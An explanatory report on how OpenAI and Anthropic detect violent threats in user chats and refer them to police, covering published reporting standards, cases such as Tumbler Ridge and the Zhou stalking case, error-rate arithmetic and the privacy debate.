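### From a flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with several stages, starting with software that scans what users write and how they behave. The software includes *classifiers*, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless, and tools that compare files with known illegal ones.

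Trained staff then read the flagged conversation along with its context and any pattern in the user's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that assesses the risk using structured criteria. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and users can appeal. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

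Anthropic's process appears similar. In the Florida case described below, its software flagged a message, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*.

A single search gives this process little information. If someone asks ChatGPT "how much oleander would it take to kill a dog", the question is ambiguous on its own. A reviewer has much more context if the same person has also complained about the neighbour's barking every night for a week. OpenAI makes the same general point, that a message can seem harmless until someone reads it as part of a pattern. In October 2025 the company said it watches for patterns of "threat actor behavior" rather than one-off messages, according to KnowTechie's *OpenAI reveals how it's battling scammers, spies, and sadbots*, although that statement mostly concerned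 organised groups.

It is also unclear whether the software examines the queries that ChatGPT writes or the pages it opens. OpenAI says the software analyses "user content and behavior", which could mean only the user's side of the conversation.

### What counts as serious enough

Both companies have published standards for contacting the police, and the wording has shifted:

| Company and date | Published standard |
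|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| OpenAI, as stated in February 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, means and time |
| Anthropic, report on late 2025 | For emergency disclosures, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person" |
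| Anthropic, September 2026 | Disclosure is allowed if the company honestly thinks it is needed to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property" |

OpenAI's criteria for identifying potential violence no longer require a user to tell ChatGPT all of whom they will attack, how and when. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that someone may be about to commit violence without revealing these details. OpenAI had begun consulting mental health and police experts about its criteria several months before the letter.

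OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) excluded self-harm cases from police referrals because these conversations are so private. ChatGPT directs the user to a crisis line instead.

Anthropic's two wordings are harder to compare because they serve different purposes. The privacy policy sets the outer limit of what the company may disclose, while the narrower wording comes from its report on government requests. Both appear in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. The two wordings don't establish that Anthropic's reviewers became more willing to call the police in 2026.

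A plan to poison a dog probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's standard, since "others" in that standard presumably means people. Anthropic's policy would allow a report, because US law generally treats pets as property, but wouldn't require one.

### The account that OpenAI banned

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

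OpenAI's software had flagged her descriptions of gun violence in June 2025. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed them. Several wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", and that under its newer rules it would refer the same account to the police.

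OpenAI's software therefore did flag her account. The failure came later, when OpenAI decided what to do, and it is still hard to say how bad that decision was. In hindsight she was dangerous, but an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now refer the account, it must be reading "imminent" fairly loosely. It is also unknown what Canadian police would have done with a report in June 2025.

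The ban achieved little, because she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but the company found that account only after her name became public. Dupré notes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged people with deactivated accounts to open new ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Seven families have sued, as did the province in September. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, the province also wants the chat logs published, which would let outsiders judge what the reviewers saw.

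### The people whom providers reported

In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida, began telling ChatGPT that he intended to kill his former girlfriend. He described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and shooting her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*, the FBI gave the county sheriff two months of Zhou's chats six days before his arrest in May.

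Zhou pleaded guilty on August 13 to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. He received eight years of probation, and the judge withheld a formal conviction.

The case is the best evidence that a provider's warning can help, because police found a real victim. She was afraid of Zhou, and he had kept contacting her after she blocked him. But the warning may have come late. IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* quotes a message in which he said he would kill her "by the end of this month". If he wrote that in March, his deadline had passed weeks before the arrest. The published accounts don't say when OpenAI contacted the FBI, so any delay could have been OpenAI's or the FBI's.

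Anthropic's best-known case moved much faster. Early on September 26, 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) reports a second message, about a new gun, at 1:07 the next morning. Court records list a felony charge dated September 30. The story reached the national press in October.

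She told deputies that she uses Claude like a diary. That could matter legally as well as morally, because the Florida statute covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. She was writing to software, and a person apparently read the messages only because the software had flagged them. Zhou was charged under the same statute but pleaded guilty, so his case did not settle the question at trial.

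Two other conversations with Anthropic's assistant reached the police in August. In San Antonio, police arrested a 22-year-old man after the FBI alerted them to messages about shooting at a nearby elementary school. In San Francisco, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest him.

OpenAI's reports can also reach authorities outside the United States. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

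None of the published accounts of these cases mentions a web search. They describe reviewers reading what people had written about violence, which most of them said they intended to commit themselves. The cases are therefore good evidence that providers can notice a threat, but hardly any evidence that they notice a dangerous search.

Questions that look more like searches have tended to come to light through criminal investigations. In April 2026, a man in Florida allegedly asked ChatGPT what happens if someone puts a human in a garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster, days before his roommate and another student disappeared. ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and he allegedly asked, "How would they find out". Prosecutors later quoted the questions in an affidavit charging him with two murders. Levenson says investigators are using chat logs much as they have long used Google searches.

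### How many reports, and how many mistakes

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, puts OpenAI's referrals at about 15 to 30 a year as of summer 2025. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual pace roughly 25 to 50 times as high. The earlier figure comes from people inside the company, and the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

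Almost nothing else is public. OpenAI hasn't published how many of the 200 referrals led to an arrest, which countries they went to, or how many conversations its staff reviewed to make them. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but links to only two news reports as evidence, one on the Brazilian farmer and one on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach that appears to be Zhou's. Anthropic's report on government requests leaves out referrals it makes on its own initiative.

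Neither company has published the two error rates needed to judge how well it detects planned violence: how often its software and reviewers miss a dangerous person, and how often they flag a harmless one. Because dangerous people are so rare, even a low rate of false flags could mean that most of the people flagged are harmless.

A service with 100 million users might have 100 who are planning an attack. Its software might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag only one in 10,000 of the other users. That would be an excellent classifier, but it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. If human reviewers then kept all 90 real cases and cleared 99 percent of the false alarms, the company would report about 190 people to the police, more than half of them harmless. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real services.

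Problems with the alerts that ChatGPT can send to parents hint at how often detection fails. A report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cited in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, found that the alerts often came late or not at all when conversations on teen accounts were about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Detecting a planned attack is a different task, but it also depends on software recognising that a conversation is serious.

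The Southport Inquiry received a list of more than 30 cases in which people used AI in connection with mass-casualty attacks, involving eleven models, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The list alone doesn't show how often providers miss such cases, because that would also require counts of the attacks that warnings prevented and the cases that a provider had flagged beforehand.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026 to the American organisation that collects such reports. This material is easier to identify than a dangerous search, because the images are illegal and software can compare a file with known ones. A question about poison is usually legal, and whether it is dangerous depends on who is asking and why.

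OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first edition will cover the second half of 2026 and include data on how well its safeguards work, but Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to any particular measure.

### What one company can see

AI providers have a large advantage over search engines because people explain themselves to a chatbot. If Zhou had used only a search engine, it might have recorded searches for the gym's opening hours and a florist. ChatGPT received the plan that connected them, along with two months of messages in which he moved from jealousy to threats against her family.

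But the provider knows only what the user chooses to write. Zhou told ChatGPT that he had guns, and his lawyer says he owned none. A reviewer can't check such a claim, whereas police can talk to the victim and search a house. The sheriff's deputy who reviewed Zhou's records had his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that his client's records also lack the replies. Without them, it can be hard to tell a plan from a story the assistant was helping to write.

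Fiction is hard to judge even when the provider can see the whole conversation. OpenAI's staff debated the case of a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of the building. The company didn't report him, and its employees don't know of any violence he has committed since. It did report a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. The published details don't make clear why only the Tennessee case met the standard for reporting.

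A provider also sees only what a person does on its own services. Zhou's harassment took place by phone, text and social media, where OpenAI couldn't see it. HeadTopics' summary of the inquiry's list includes a 2025 attack in Delhi for which an engineer researched explosives on both ChatGPT and YouTube. OpenAI and Google each had only part of that research, which may have looked less serious than the whole.

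Someone who wants to avoid notice can spread questions across several assistants or run an open-weight model that no company monitors. The Tumbler Ridge shooter avoided notice with only a second account at the same company. If a dangerous question comes through a developer's agent, the provider may not know which person asked it.

Companies could close some of these gaps by sharing the names of users they have flagged, but a user whom one reviewer flagged by mistake would then be flagged on other assistants too.

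Referrals can also come too late. According to Dupré, the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT for help with his gun's safety catch just before the shooting. A referral at that point could not have passed through software, two rounds of human review and the FBI in time, although he had earlier asked whether a shooting there would make the news.

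### Whether this is surveillance of private thought

The journalist Al-Sibai reported that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its staff could read threatening chats and pass them to the police. The objection is that people use assistants to think, and write down anger they will never act on, as they might in a diary. A company that reports them treats a thought as a plan. The librarians who opposed keyword warrants would add that people who expect to be watched stop asking about some subjects.

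Wrongly reporting someone also does harm. In the debate over whom to report, those at OpenAI who favored caution pointed to the distress that a young person and their family feel when police arrive unannounced.

Altman has called the lack of privacy for AI conversations a "huge issue". He said he was "very afraid" of governments using chat logs for surveillance, though he was willing to give up some privacy for collective safety. Nils Gilman, a historian, wants a legal privilege for these conversations like the one that protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer.

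One reply is that a therapist's confidentiality also has limits. In many American states, a therapist may or must warn someone a patient seriously threatens to kill. The comparison is reasonable, but a therapist is better placed to judge a threat because they have met the patient and can ask what they meant. A reviewer at OpenAI works from a transcript, perhaps with a mental health expert to consult.

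Two hundred referrals in three months is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the software has to examine conversations on an enormous scale to find them. EFF made the same complaint about keyword warrants. Reporting a customer also involves less oversight than a keyword warrant, because a company can decide to do it on its own, while police need a judge's approval for the warrant.

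The case for reporting seems stronger when a user makes an explicit threat against an identifiable person. Zhou's former girlfriend had a serious interest in his threat being reported, and his own words left reviewers relatively little to guess. The case is much weaker for searches. A company could have caught Kurtz from his query alone only by treating a search for a stranger's address as suspicious, and people routinely make such searches to deliver parcels or buy houses. With a standard low enough to catch him, companies would report a great many innocent people to the police, and reviewers would have to read far more private conversations to decide whom to report.

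OpenAI is also trying measures that don't involve the police. Under safeguards it announced on October 30, 2026, ChatGPT can end a chat in which somebody keeps fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. ChatGPT will also limit the practical information about weapons it gives teenagers, even when a question looks harmless. This way, OpenAI doesn't have to guess which teenagers are dangerous, but all the others get worse answers too.
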